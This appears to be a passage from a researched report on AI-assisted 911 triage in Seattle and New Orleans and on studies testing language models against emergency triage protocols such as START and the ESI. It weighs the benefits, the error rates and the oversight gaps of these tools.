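Seattle and New Orleans have used AI on live calls to 911, the American emergency number, since late 2023. Neither has published a test comparable to the randomised trials of the software in Copenhagen and the two Swedish regions. In Seattle, software from Corti, which also built Copenhagen's cardiac-arrest alerts, suggests which medical callers a dispatcher could transfer to a nurse instead of sending an ambulance. In New Orleans, an automated voice answers some calls from people near a crash that someone has already reported. Both cities are trying to keep scarce staff free for urgent calls, but software errors have different consequences for callers in each city.

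### Seattle's nurse line

American Medical Response (AMR), a private contractor, carries most Seattle 911 patients who need only basic care on the way to the hospital. In 2022 the Seattle Fire Department began transferring some callers with minor problems to AMR's nurse line in Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a remote consultation, send the caller to a clinic by Uber, or order an ambulance. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins has defended the line as a way to cope with rising demand. The department received 197,926 calls of all kinds in 2025 and sent crews to 108,763 incidents, according to the City of Seattle's *Seattle Fire proposes new technology for fire medical and rescue responses* (2026).

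Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the department also changed AMR's contract in 2022. AMR generally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. The new terms exempt ambulances ordered by nurses from both the time standards and the city's tracking.

Corti's software became part of this arrangement in December 2023. It analyses every medical call as the caller speaks and shows the dispatcher a message when a call seems to suit the nurse line. Scoggins told the city council that the software uses the caller's words, pace and tone, whereas the version in the Copenhagen trial used only words. Dispatchers can ignore the message without penalty.

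Suppose a 66-year-old woman calls because she has been vomiting since morning and feels weak. The software flags the call, the dispatcher agrees, and the woman speaks to a nurse. After more questions, the nurse decides she needs to go to hospital and orders an ambulance. Because a nurse ordered it, no time standard applies, and the city will not know when it arrives. If the dispatcher had ignored the prompt and ordered an AMR ambulance directly, the company would have had to meet the city's time standard.

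### From the 2019 memo to the 2026 hearing

Few people outside the department knew about the prompts until The Seattle Times published *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026). The sequence below comes from the newspaper's reports over the following months.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | The department agrees to share 911 calls with Corti. A city technology officer warns it about equity risks. |
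| 2022 | The nurse line opens, without time standards for the ambulances it orders. |
| December 2023 | Live prompts begin. |
| Late May 2026 | The department confirms the prompts, two months after the newspaper began asking. |
| 14 June 2026 | The Seattle Times publishes its report. |
| 8 September 2026 | The city council's public safety committee questions fire officials. |
| Early November 2026 | The Seattle Times reports on the 2019 memo. |

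The 2019 agreement gave Corti access to calls to train its software. Around the same time, the department rebuilt its call-taking process on that software. Chris Lombard, an assistant fire chief, says that until December 2023 the AI only checked whether dispatchers had asked the right questions on completed calls. Staff could review a small percentage of calls by hand, and the software could cover many more. Boston's ambulance service has used Corti in the same way.

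The technology officer wrote her memo at this early stage. She knew of research showing that AI could worsen racial and gender bias, and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). She recommended several precautions, including a plan to share details with the public, but they apparently had little effect. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) adds that the memo covered accents and disabilities as well as race, and that experts who learned of it want the department to suspend the prompts until a public evaluation is complete.

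The memo came four years before the prompts, so it can't have covered them, but it shows that the department had a warning and a list of precautions before it moved from checking finished calls to influencing live ones. That move should have led to a new review, because an error in a live prompt can affect whether a patient gets an ambulance, not just the feedback a dispatcher receives.

### Prompts towards a smaller response

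The prompts, as the department describes them, suggest only one change, from an ambulance to the nurse line. They can correct a dispatcher who is about to over-triage a minor complaint, but the system has no message for one who is about to transfer someone with a serious illness to the nurse line.

Copenhagen and Hamilton County, Tennessee, use similar software to prompt a larger response, the opposite of its use in Seattle. In Hamilton County, keyword detection alerts supervisors to critical incidents so that they can listen in and make sure the right responders go, according to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025). A false prompt in Seattle can leave a sick person without an ambulance, while a false alarm in the other two systems takes up a supervisor's attention or a crew's time.

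There is a good argument for prompting towards the nurse line, as Seattle does. Dispatch systems over-triage heavily, probably in part because dispatchers fear blame for sending too little help, and the prompt might offset that. But it will do more good than harm only if nearly all the callers it redirects can safely wait, and the department has not shown that they can.

The best-known result is the increase in calls transferred to the nurse line. In a 2024 Corti news release, Michael Sayre, the department's medical director, credited the company's technology with a 50% increase. The department told Beekman in May 2026 that the true figure was 32%. That figure compares two periods without a control group, so part of the increase may come from other changes, such as a growing number of calls.

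Suppose dispatchers transferred 1,000 callers in some period before the prompts and 1,320 in an equal period afterwards, and that the prompts caused all 320 additional transfers. A service that regards a missed emergency as 19 times as bad as a needless ambulance trip should accept the change only if fewer than 16 (5%) of those 320 callers had a true emergency. At 16, the harm from missed emergencies would equal that of 16 × 19 = 304 needless trips, which is the number avoided. If the service regards a miss as only four times as bad, the limit rises to 64. The department has published neither the number of missed emergencies nor the ratio it would accept.

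Corti replied that the increase was in line with the department's protocols. That suggests the additional callers met the written criteria for the nurse line, but it doesn't show that the criteria are safe.

Dispatchers had been using the nurse line at different rates, and Sayre hoped that the software's prompts would make them more consistent. In a 2025 symposium presentation, he said that this had not happened. Transfers can rise without becoming more consistent. For example, if one dispatcher transferred 5% of callers and another transferred 15%, and both increased their transfers by 32%, their rates would rise to 6.6% and 19.8%, and a caller's chance of getting an ambulance would depend even more on who answered.

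Sayre nevertheless said that the department had now "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it on calls about more severe or urgent conditions. The results are weak grounds for that step, because transfers rose but dispatchers still differed from one another as much as before. The Swedish researchers got a small positive result in a randomised trial and still wanted further tests before anyone relied on their score for more urgent patients.

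### Errors that the city cannot count

Under-triage on the nurse line is much harder to notice than over-triage, where a crew arrives and finds someone who did not need it. Once a dispatcher transfers a call, Scoggins told the council, it is out of the department's system and "up to AMR to track". The city can therefore count the ambulances it avoids sending, but not the delays that result from transfers. A rise in transfers will look like a success even if the additional callers had early sepsis rather than sore throats.

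The nurse is a safeguard because she has more time than the dispatcher and can ask about medicines, earlier illnesses and how the symptoms have changed. She probably catches many wrong prompts. When she finds a mistake, she can order an ambulance, but she can't restore the time standard that the caller lost through the transfer. The policy treats every transferred patient as low-risk, even after a nurse has decided that the patient needs an ambulance to hospital.

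Changing this does not require changing the software. Some other cities with nurse lines track the waits for ambulances that nurses order and set time standards for them. Matt Zavadsky, who once managed the 911 system in Fort Worth, Texas, told reporters that industry experts want strong local oversight of such lines, according to EMS1. Bob Kettle, who chairs Seattle's public safety committee, wants the city to track the waits and consider time standards. But AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before it expires. Scoggins said the department had not yet asked for a change.

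Seattle may already have some of the means to find under-triage. *March 2026 Updates* (Seattle Innovation & Performance, 2026) describes software that the city and the University of Washington built to link 911 dispatch records to medical outcomes. If the linked records include callers transferred to the nurse line, analysts could look for those who died or entered intensive care within a few days. They would still need AMR's records to find out how long each person waited for an ambulance.

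In May 2026 the department had no figures on whether AI was improving outcomes for callers. At the September hearing, officials said that the University of Washington was evaluating the program's effectiveness, but they gave no details, so the measure could be anything from ambulance trips avoided to patients harmed. A convincing evaluation would show a random half of the prompts and hide the rest, as Copenhagen did, then follow callers in both groups until they received care. It would also need many callers, because serious harm should be rare among people with apparently minor complaints.

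### Pamela Hogan's wait

Reports about the AI often mention Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree who called 911 in 2022. A dispatcher transferred her to the nurse line, which ordered an ambulance. She waited more than ten hours and called 911 back several times. Her estate sued the city and AMR, alleging that she died without receiving care. AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

Some summaries describe the AI as partly responsible. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an entry in an AI incident database, states that the software contributed to delayed responses and at least one wrongful-death lawsuit. The text is labeled as AI-generated, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. If the department's account is accurate, the claim about the lawsuit is wrong, because Hogan called at least a year before the live prompts began.

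Corti's chief executive wrote that AI had given Seattle's dispatchers "real-time, data-driven support" since 2019, but according to Lombard, the AI only reviewed finished calls until late 2023. Lombard's account is more specific, and nothing in Beekman's reporting suggests that a prompt appeared on Hogan's call.

Her case is evidence about the nurse line. Her wait complied with AMR's contract because of an exemption that still applied when the council met in September 2026. The prompts now send more people into a system that allows such waits, and the city can't say whether hers was exceptional. A safer rule could have taken her repeated calls into account, for example by requiring a dispatcher to reassess anyone who calls back while waiting.

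### Accents, disabilities and distress

Speech recognition does not work equally well for everyone. *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026), co-written by the linguist Emily Bender, argues that a city can't rely on such a system until someone has tested it on all the kinds of speech its callers use, including regional and ethnic accents and the speech of second-language speakers, people of different ages, and people whose disabilities affect how they speak. Bender and Muldowney add that the technology tends to work best when people are fairly calm, which 911 callers often aren't.

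This expert argument is about speech technology in general and includes no error rates for Seattle. The closest measurements in emergency dispatch come from Copenhagen, where a language barrier was present in 23% of the cardiac arrests that Corti's model missed. That figure doesn't isolate the software's errors, because the barrier may also have kept the dispatcher from getting a clear description. Franziska Roesner, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Beekman that she had no idea how the department had accounted for the risk of biased treatment.

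The harm from a recognition error depends on the design of the prompt. Suppose a man having a stroke says that his head hurts and his arm has gone numb, but his speech is slurred, which is itself a symptom, and the software transcribes only the headache. If a mild complaint is enough to trigger a prompt, the software may suggest the nurse line. A more cautious design would require clear evidence that the problem was minor, and would show no prompt when much of the speech was unintelligible. The man would then get whatever response the dispatcher had planned. Public descriptions of the Seattle system do not specify which design it uses.

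A test for bias would also need data on callers' medical outcomes. Seattle could compare transferred callers with different accents or disabilities and see whether one group more often turned out to be seriously ill. Miller and colleagues made a similar comparison between Black and white patients with the same SOFA score. Equal transfer rates would not rule out bias, because one group might include more people who needed an ambulance.

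Dispatchers also misunderstand accents and impaired speech, and a well-tested program might help them. But the software is likely to struggle with some of the same callers, so dispatchers may have the most trouble catching its mistakes on the calls where its prompts are least reliable. They can at least ask the caller to repeat something.

### What callers and the public were told

The department did not tell callers that AI was analysing what they said, and its website carried no notice. The Urbanist, a local news site, had mentioned Corti in an account of the city's AI pilots, but described it as analysing non-emergency calls. The department pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but couldn't give Beekman a detailed account of the payments.

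Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires a review of technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. Nobody had reviewed the prompts under that ordinance. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the University of Washington, said he didn't see how the department could avoid a review. The department has followed a more public process for other tools. In July 2026 it proposed a system for aerial views of fires and rescues, which needs approval from the council and the mayor. The department estimated that it would have used the system 2,589 times in 2025, whereas Corti's software analyses every medical call.

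Seattle Fire Department's *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) for a second Corti product shows how much the department can disclose. The product is an app that transcribes conversations between ambulance crews and patients, and in August 2026 the department planned to start a pilot of at least six months. The assessment explains who handles the data and what could go wrong, and says that patients may refuse. A crew member corrects the transcript before an LLM extracts the medical details, then checks the result, but during a 911 call nobody has time to correct a transcript before a prompt appears.

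Publishing the assessment was better than publishing nothing, but its notice to patients is inaccurate. Crews are to tell patients that no information will be stored outside their official medical record, but according to the same document, Corti hosts the transcripts in its own cloud until they are deleted. The assessment also covers only the note-taking app, not the more consequential 911 prompts.

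Telling each caller about the AI would do little good. A notice at the start of the call would take up time, and a caller with an emergency has no other number to try, as Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman. Bender and Muldowney also doubt that anyone could give meaningful consent in that situation. Telling the whole city is more useful, because residents and councillors could ask about error rates before the system affects a call, and a caller whom a dispatcher wrongly transferred could find out whether a prompt played a part.

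### The department's and Corti's replies

Both mainly reply that people make the decisions. A Corti spokesperson said that trained dispatchers make every decision under the department's protocols, and that the company supports their clinical judgement. Councillor Rob Saka welcomed this approach at the September hearing. KIRO 7's *'Humans must be in the loop'* (2026) quotes Saka as wanting people involved from end to end.

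Human control is a useful protection, and it is stronger because dispatchers aren't penalized for ignoring prompts. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates warned that incentives to agree with the AI could weaken it. But the prompts are meant to change what dispatchers do, and the department's medical director credited them with increasing transfers. The department therefore can't treat the dispatcher's final say as proof that the software has little influence.

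Dispatchers may also follow these prompts more readily than Copenhagen's alerts, because a transfer frees an ambulance. The Swedish dispatchers mostly followed their software, and doing so required no additional resources. Seattle has not published how often its dispatchers accept a prompt. That rate would show how often the human check changes the outcome, and if dispatchers reject many prompts, the records of those cases would show where the software goes wrong.

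Corti says it does not own Seattle's data and may not use it to train models for other customers, although it has used the calls to train the AI for Seattle. Lombard said confidential information was not at risk and promised to be open about AI from now on. Mayor Katie Wilson's office is preparing a public framework for AI and a way to reassess uses the city has already authorised. These replies answer some of the complaints about secrecy but do not show how many sick people the prompts have helped send to the nurse line.

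### New Orleans: one question near a crash

New Orleans uses AI for a narrower purpose. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the city's 911 centre, was struggling with surges of calls about the same event. Carbyne, which supplies its call-handling software, found from the data that a crash during the morning or evening rush hour could produce hundreds of calls, and someone ringing about a heart attack would join the queue behind them. The centre's director, Karl Fasold, estimates that it is also about 40% short of full staffing.

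OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026) sets out the rule. Someone must already have reported a crash, and the centre must have notified responders. The AI then answers a new call only if both of these conditions hold:

- all operators are busy;
- the call comes from within 200 metres of the reported crash.

The automated voice says that the caller has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether the call is about the crash at that location. If the answer is anything other than "yes", in any language, the caller goes back into the queue for a human. If it is "yes", the voice says the centre knows about the crash. It tells callers who were involved or have more information to stay on the line, and says others may hang up. The centre keeps a recording and the usual data for every call.

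In a hypothetical case, six operators are busy and 40 people are waiting to report the same crash when a woman elsewhere in the city calls because her husband has collapsed. If each call takes a minute, she waits between six and seven minutes. If 36 of the 40 confirm that they are calling about the crash and hang up, she waits about a minute, which could save her husband's life if his heart has stopped.

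Government Technology's *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* reports Fasold's estimate that the tool saves call-takers at least two hours a day. But the article omits the first condition, that all operators are busy, and says that anyone calling from within 200 metres of a crash goes straight to the AI. The omission matters because the AI helps callers who would otherwise be waiting, but would delay them if an operator were free to answer at once.

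### Why the default is a human

The AI asks one question, and only one answer lets a caller leave without speaking to an operator. It does not estimate how ill anyone is or set a priority. Silence, confusion, a scream or a description of a different emergency should all return the caller to the queue. The system is therefore designed so that most speech recognition failures delay the caller instead of ending the call. For example, a caller with a strong accent whose "yes" the software fails to recognise still reaches an operator.

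Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* describes a caller with an unrelated emergency as going immediately to a human dispatcher, but OPCD says the caller returns to the queue. Because the AI answers only when every operator is busy, the caller may still have to wait. OPCD does not say whether callers keep their original place. If they do, the AI's question barely delays them. If they go to the back, someone with an unrelated emergency near a crash waits longer than someone a few streets away.

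The remaining danger is that a caller answers "yes" by mistake. A circle with a radius of 200 metres covers about 12.6 hectares, enough for several blocks, and could contain a second crash that the caller takes for the first. A caller may also have new information without realising that it matters. For example, a driver who seemed well when the first caller reported a minor collision may since have become drowsy. A passer-by who sees this would be right to answer "yes", but may hang up on hearing that help is coming. The instruction to stay on the line reduces this risk, but an untrained bystander still has to decide what counts as further information.

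OPCD says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily since it came into use in autumn 2023, but gives no results. The useful figures would be how many people said "yes" and hung up, and how often a review of the recording or a later call showed that an operator should have spoken to them.

### The first calls from Bourbon Street

On 1 January 2025 a man drove a pickup truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street, killing 14 people. According to Government Technology, an AI agent answered the first two 911 calls and routed them to a human. Fasold said the event was classified as a hit-and-run crash for roughly 20 seconds.

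The account is hard to reconcile with OPCD's rule that the AI answers only after someone has reported a crash. Under that rule, it should not have taken the first calls about a new one. Another crash nearby may already have been in the system, or police or other responders may have reported the attack before the public did, and a dispatcher entered it as a hit-and-run. The tool may also have had a wider scope at the time. OPCD's *Orleans Parish Communication District to be the First to Implement Carbyne's New* (2023) announced it for any spike in calls about the same incident and did not mention a limit to crashes. The article doesn't establish which explanation is right, or whether a person or a program chose the classification.

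Going by the reported facts, the default worked, because both callers reached a human. The article mentions no delay or harm from the 20 seconds of misclassification, and an operator might also have first entered a truck hitting pedestrians as a hit-and-run. The possible effect on the next callers matters more.

If the system listed a hit-and-run on Bourbon Street and every operator was busy, a witness who had seen a truck hit people and called 911 would hear a voice ask whether the call was about that crash. The witness would truthfully say yes, but might know that dozens of people were hurt or that the driver did it on purpose, while the dispatcher still believed there was one victim. The fiftieth call about a rush-hour collision usually adds nothing, but later calls about a mass-casualty incident may be how the centre learns the number of casualties, where they are and whether the danger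 is over.

A stricter rule would let the AI answer only after a crew has reached the scene and confirmed what happened. That would protect against events that look like ordinary crashes at first, but it would remove much of the benefit, since many duplicate calls presumably arrive before the crew does. A less restrictive safeguard would be to have the AI ask a second question, such as whether anyone is badly hurt, and return the caller to the queue unless the answer is a clear "no". Another would be to switch the tool off when calls come in faster than they do for a typical crash.

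### A false headline and a real gap in disclosure

New Orleans announced its tool in June 2023, before using it, so its public disclosure was better than Seattle's. The tool still does not tell callers explicitly that they are talking to an AI, although Government Technology describes the voice as obviously not human. That omission matters less than Seattle's because the tool asks only one question and defaults to a human. Adding the word "automated" might still encourage callers with complicated news to wait for an operator.

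Despite the announcement, the Shreveport Times reported in August 2026 that AI would answer New Orleans 911 calls instead of a human, and national outlets repeated the story. Worried residents contacted the mayor's office and the council before the newspaper corrected it. Fasold told Axios that a mistake by an AI handling a 911 call could kill someone, and that the agency would never take that chance. He said an error would only be an inconvenience on 311, the information line where OPCD is preparing to use an AI agent.

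The distinction between the two lines is sensible, but Fasold's assurance about 911 is too strong, because the AI handles the whole conversation when a caller says "yes" and hangs up. OPCD has made a fatal mistake unlikely by restricting the conditions, and has accepted a small remaining risk so that other callers can get through sooner. That decision is defensible, and the public could judge it better if the agency described it as triage and published its audits.

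### How many American centres use AI

AI has spread quickly in American 911 centres. In 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing it to manage calls, and only for non-emergency calls, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's summary, *AI bots help understaffed overworked 911 dispatch centers*. By December 2026, 42% of centres in the survey that Carey reports were using, piloting or evaluating AI.

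The 42% figure covers every kind of AI and combines routine use with trials and with centres that are only considering a purchase, so it does not measure how many centres use AI to triage emergencies. The respondents were individual staff, so the share of centres could differ if several of them worked at the same one. Respondents broadly agreed that AI would never replace human public safety workers.

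Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response* reports an earlier survey in which the figure was also 42%, but for centres that were not yet using AI and were interested in it. Among centres that had adopted AI, a quarter used it for live transcription and 19% for translation, while 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. But 49% of respondents named automated triage among the features that would most reduce their workload, so demand for it far exceeded its use.

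Seattle and New Orleans are therefore unusual in letting AI influence what happens to a 911 caller, but they may not remain so. In 2025, Seattle's department gave tours and demonstrations of Corti's technology to visitors from Dallas, Alaska, Taiwan and the Coast Guard. The neighbouring Snohomish and Kitsap counties have begun using AI agents to answer their non-emergency lines, and Snohomish also has an AI assistant for staff who take emergency calls. Government Technology reports that little national policy governs AI in emergency response, which leaves each centre to choose its own conditions, audits and notices.

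## Language models asked to apply triage rules

Developers trained the models behind Copenhagen's alerts and the Swedish risk score on thousands of local cases. A large language model (LLM) can instead follow a protocol such as START included in its prompt, the text sent to the model with each case. Researchers call this zero-shot prompting if the prompt contains only instructions, and few-shot prompting if it also contains worked examples, such as descriptions of casualties with the correct tags and the reasons for them. Since 2023, researchers have tested LLMs on simulated casualties, emergency-department records and patients' questions.

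### The same rule as a prompt and as code

A programmer can write START in about a dozen lines of ordinary code. The program needs a few facts, such as whether the casualty can walk and how fast they are breathing, and the same facts always produce the same tag. It can't skip a check, and details outside its inputs can't affect the result. An LLM builds its answer a word or part of a word at a time, usually with some randomness, and nothing forces it to work through START's checks in order. It may instead give the tag that usually goes with similar descriptions.

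Code's weakness is that it needs the facts in the right form. Suppose a paramedic says over the radio that a man is breathing about 35 times a minute and won't squeeze her hand. An LLM can turn this into a breathing rate of 35 and a failure to obey commands, and the code then returns a red tag. If the paramedic says only that his vital signs look okay, the inputs START needs are missing. The code can stop and prompt for them, but an LLM applying the whole rule may guess.

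An LLM is therefore useful for reading speech and notes, but adds little to applying START. Some hospital scales leave more to judgement. The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients into five levels, partly by the tests and treatments they will probably need, as *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* explains. Those needs can't be read directly from a pulse or a breathing rate, so there is more reason to have an LLM apply the ESI as well as read the speech and notes.

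### GPT-4's tags under START

Franc and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, tested GPT-4 in September 2023. Five disaster physicians independently wrote nine prompts. The researchers combined each prompt with 391 simulated patients and sent every combination to GPT-4 ten times, making 35,190 queries. Two specialists had set the correct triage tags, and a third settled the 46 cases they disagreed on.

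| Correct tag | Patients | GPT-4 agreed | Over-triaged | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 35 | 80.9% | – | 19.1% |
| Yellow | 130 | 50.8% | 45.0% | 4.2% |
| Green | 201 | 69.4% | 30.6% | Under 0.1% |
| Black | 25 | 64.6% | 35.4% | – |
| All | 391 | 63.9% | 32.9% | 3.1% |

The overall under-triage rate of 3.1% looks low mainly because few patients were red. GPT-4 gave red patients too low a priority almost a fifth of the time. It also over-triaged nearly half of the yellow patients, which in a disaster would fill the red group with people who could wait. A meta-analysis cited by Franc and colleagues found that people using START triaged correctly 73% of the time, with 14% over-triage and 10% under-triage, but they were triaging different patients.

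The researchers measured consistency with a method that factories use to check measuring instruments. Repeatability is how much the result varies when the same prompt and patient are used again, and reproducibility is how much it varies between prompts. GPT-4 returned the same tag all ten times for 1,735 of the 3,519 combinations of prompt and patient (49.3%). For 99 combinations, the ten tags ranged from red to black.

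Franc and colleagues attributed 14% of the total variation to repeated runs and about 4% to differences between prompts, and concluded that wording mattered less than GPT-4's inconsistency. But the choice of prompt still made a large difference to accuracy, which ranged from 46.7% with the worst prompt to 72.0% with the best. The prompt with the most consistent results was the second least accurate, at 54.4%, so consistency alone doesn't make a good tool. Every prompt also ended with an instruction to answer only with a colour, so GPT-4 couldn't write out START's checks before choosing, which may have reduced both accuracy and consistency.

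### Synthetic casualties

Real disasters produce too few records for large tests, so some researchers generate cases with software. In *Syn-STARTS*, Hagiwara, Nonaka and colleagues (2025) used the language model Llama 3.1 70B to generate casualty cases, each with a tag, a set of vital signs and a short description. Ordinary code then checked that the vital signs led to that tag under START, and other automatic checks compared the description with the vital signs. They kept 2,000 cases that passed. Three doctors who saw pairs of synthetic and expert-written cases could not tell which was which.

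The six LLMs tested were mostly more accurate on synthetic cases than on expert-written ones. When both sets had the same mix of triage tags, Claude Opus 4 was right on 92% of the synthetic cases and 66% of the expert-written ones. GPT-4 scored 85% and 72%, and GPT-3.5 scored 85% and 57%. The synthetic descriptions were also more uniform, with about 187 different words in a set of 54 cases, compared with 310 in the expert-written set.

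Part of the gap may come from the prompt, which Hagiwara and colleagues took from earlier work. It defines the four categories but leaves out START's checks. "Minor", for example, means fairly minor injuries that are unlikely to get worse over several days. The man who walked away from the overturned bus with an injured belly is green under START because he can walk, but he doesn't fit that definition, so a model that followed the prompt would get his case wrong. Such conflicts should be rarer in the synthetic set, because the generator wrote each description to suit its tag. The published green examples are people walking around with scratches and scrapes.

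Hagiwara and colleagues argue that synthetic cases can stand in for expert-written ones because the models' scores on the two sets were strongly correlated (0.92). That correlation depends heavily on Mistral 7B, a small model that did badly on both. Among the other five models, it is about 0.55. The synthetic cases can be used to identify a very weak model, but they poorly predict how well a strong one would do on harder cases.

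Synthetic cases let researchers control the mix of patients, which by itself affects accuracy. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 85% to 78% when Hagiwara and colleagues used equal numbers of cases for each triage tag. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.1% accuracy across six models, but half of its 50 cases needed immediate emergency care, so a program that sent everyone to an emergency department would have scored 50%.

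Kitware, an American software company, compared prompts with and without a triage protocol. The work was part of DARPA's In the Moment, a military programme on matching AI to human decision-makers. In *Aligning a Large Language Model Protocol-Based Medical Triage Decision Making*, Veenhuis, Bray and colleagues simulated 15 minutes of physiology for 1,000 synthetic casualties with battlefield injuries. They worked out the correct tags under START, SALT and the British military's BCD Sieve, and described each casualty's condition in text. Their LLM-based system, ALIGN, then tagged every casualty both without a protocol and with each of the three.

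Without a protocol, the system tended to under-triage, giving too many green and yellow tags and too few red ones. Adding a protocol improved the results for all three rules, and adding worked examples improved them further, with START doing best. But with the examples, more yellow casualties got red tags under SALT and BCD Sieve. Veenhuis and colleagues suspect that too few of the examples were yellow. If so, a planner who gives the system mostly severe examples may push it towards over-triage without changing the protocol.

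*LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark* (Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman, 2025) simulates field conditions in another way, using real emergency-department records from the research database MIMIC-IV-ED. One version of the data includes laboratory results, and the other has only the vital signs, observations and notes that a medic might have at a disaster. LLMs helped to clean and combine the data but did not triage the patients. The benchmark is for models that predict whether patients will enter intensive care or die in hospital, so it doesn't test whether an LLM can follow START. Its patients also did not come from a disaster.

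### Emergency-department records

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, tested DeepSeek-V3 on nurses' notes from 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital. In one version, the model worked from a prompt alone. The other used retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searched the city's triage guidelines and 3,000 past visits for relevant passages and similar patients, then added them to the prompt. This gave the model a new set of worked examples for each patient. Senior nurses set the correct triage levels without seeing the original decisions.

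In *Subgroup Differences in Agreement Between an Algorithm Guided Large Language Model and Routine Triage*, Halıcı, Cesur and Çelik (2026) gave a large language model the five-level triage algorithm used at their hospital in Turkey. They then entered the age, sex, complaint, long-term illnesses and vital signs of 1,960 adults and compared the model's answers with the levels staff had assigned. They say they used ChatGPT 5.2 between August and October 2025, which was apparently before OpenAI released that version.

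*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) used 10,030 American hospital records to compare a prompted GPT-5.2 with a system in which a statistical model set the ESI level. The statistical model's inputs included age, sex, main complaint and a list of symptoms marked as present or absent.

| System | Correct level | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompt only | 54.2% | 1.7% | 28.8% |
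| DeepSeek-V3 with guidelines and past cases | 80.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with the hospital's algorithm | 64.6% | 13.3% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompt only | 57.5% | 13.1% | 29.5% |
| Statistical model | 42.8% | 29.8% | 27.4% |

The rows are not directly comparable. Wong and Wong counted an error as under-triage or over-triage only if it moved a patient between three broad bands, while the other rows include every move between five levels. The Turkish figures are calculated from Halıcı and colleagues' full table of results, which doesn't match the 71.3% accuracy in their abstract.

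Retrieving guidelines and past cases helped DeepSeek-V3 mainly by reducing over-triage. Wong and Wong also compared triage decisions for 226 patients with their later outcomes. With retrieval, the model flagged 124 of the 130 patients who turned out to be at high risk, while the nurses who first saw them flagged 117. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and the retrieved cases came from that same hospital.

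Under-triage rates are higher when calculated only among urgent patients. In Halıcı and colleagues' table, staff rated 460 patients as urgent, and the model put 170 of them (37%) in a non-urgent category, usually the one just below. Heerschap and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 under-triaged 67% of patients at the most urgent ESI level, nearly all by one level. The nurses who set those levels had seen the patients and their vital signs, while GPT-5.2 had access to neither, so some of these disagreements reflect missing information.

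The statistical model shows that a fixed procedure can be consistent and still inaccurate. In a smaller test on 40 cases, it assigned each patient the same level in all 20 runs. But it treated any symptom missing from the notes as absent, and it under-triaged more than twice as often as GPT-5.2, even though the researchers measured its accuracy on the same records they had fitted it to. This shows what can go wrong when free text is turned into inputs for a fixed rule, but it isn't evidence against coding START, because the statistical model was not a coded protocol. None of these three studies tested the arrangement in the radio example, in which an LLM extracts the facts, code applies a published protocol, and the system asks about anything missing.

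### Calls from the ambulance

*Trauma triage is challenging* (Goldbaum, 2026) describes how surgeons at the University at Buffalo tested an LLM on the reading part of the task, using transcripts from 133 cases in which an ambulance crew called ahead about an injured child. These calls are short, often noisy and full of hesitation, and more than 98% of the words in the transcripts were not medical. The LLM cut the transcripts by about 80%, picked out facts such as vital signs and how the injury happened, and recommended what size of trauma team to have ready.

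The LLM's triage was about as accurate as that of the trauma staff. Staff who had made a wrong decision had three times the odds of correcting it after seeing the LLM's output. Goldbaum's article doesn't name the model, separate under-triage from over-triage, or report how often the output led staff to abandon a correct decision. Without that last figure, the study can't establish that staff made better decisions overall, because some may have followed wrong suggestions, as the radiologists did with mammograms.

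*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports that using ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 through their websites was too slow for emergencies.

### Changing only the patient's race, sex or age

Researchers can test an LLM for bias by changing one detail in a case and leaving the rest alone. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to OpenAI's consumer health service. The researchers wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as lack of insurance.

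ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference was not statistically significant, but the data are compatible with anything from a rate 8 percentage points higher for white patients to one 14 points higher for Black patients. Results for men and women were similarly inconclusive. In one case of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, the service under-triaged four of eight versions with a Black patient and one of eight with a white patient, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that earlier work found race and sex effects in general-purpose LLMs, and suggest that OpenAI may have added safeguards to this product. Their test was too small to determine whether the product has such effects.

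Reassurance from friends or relatives had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Only slightly more than half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and most of the new recommendations stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable.

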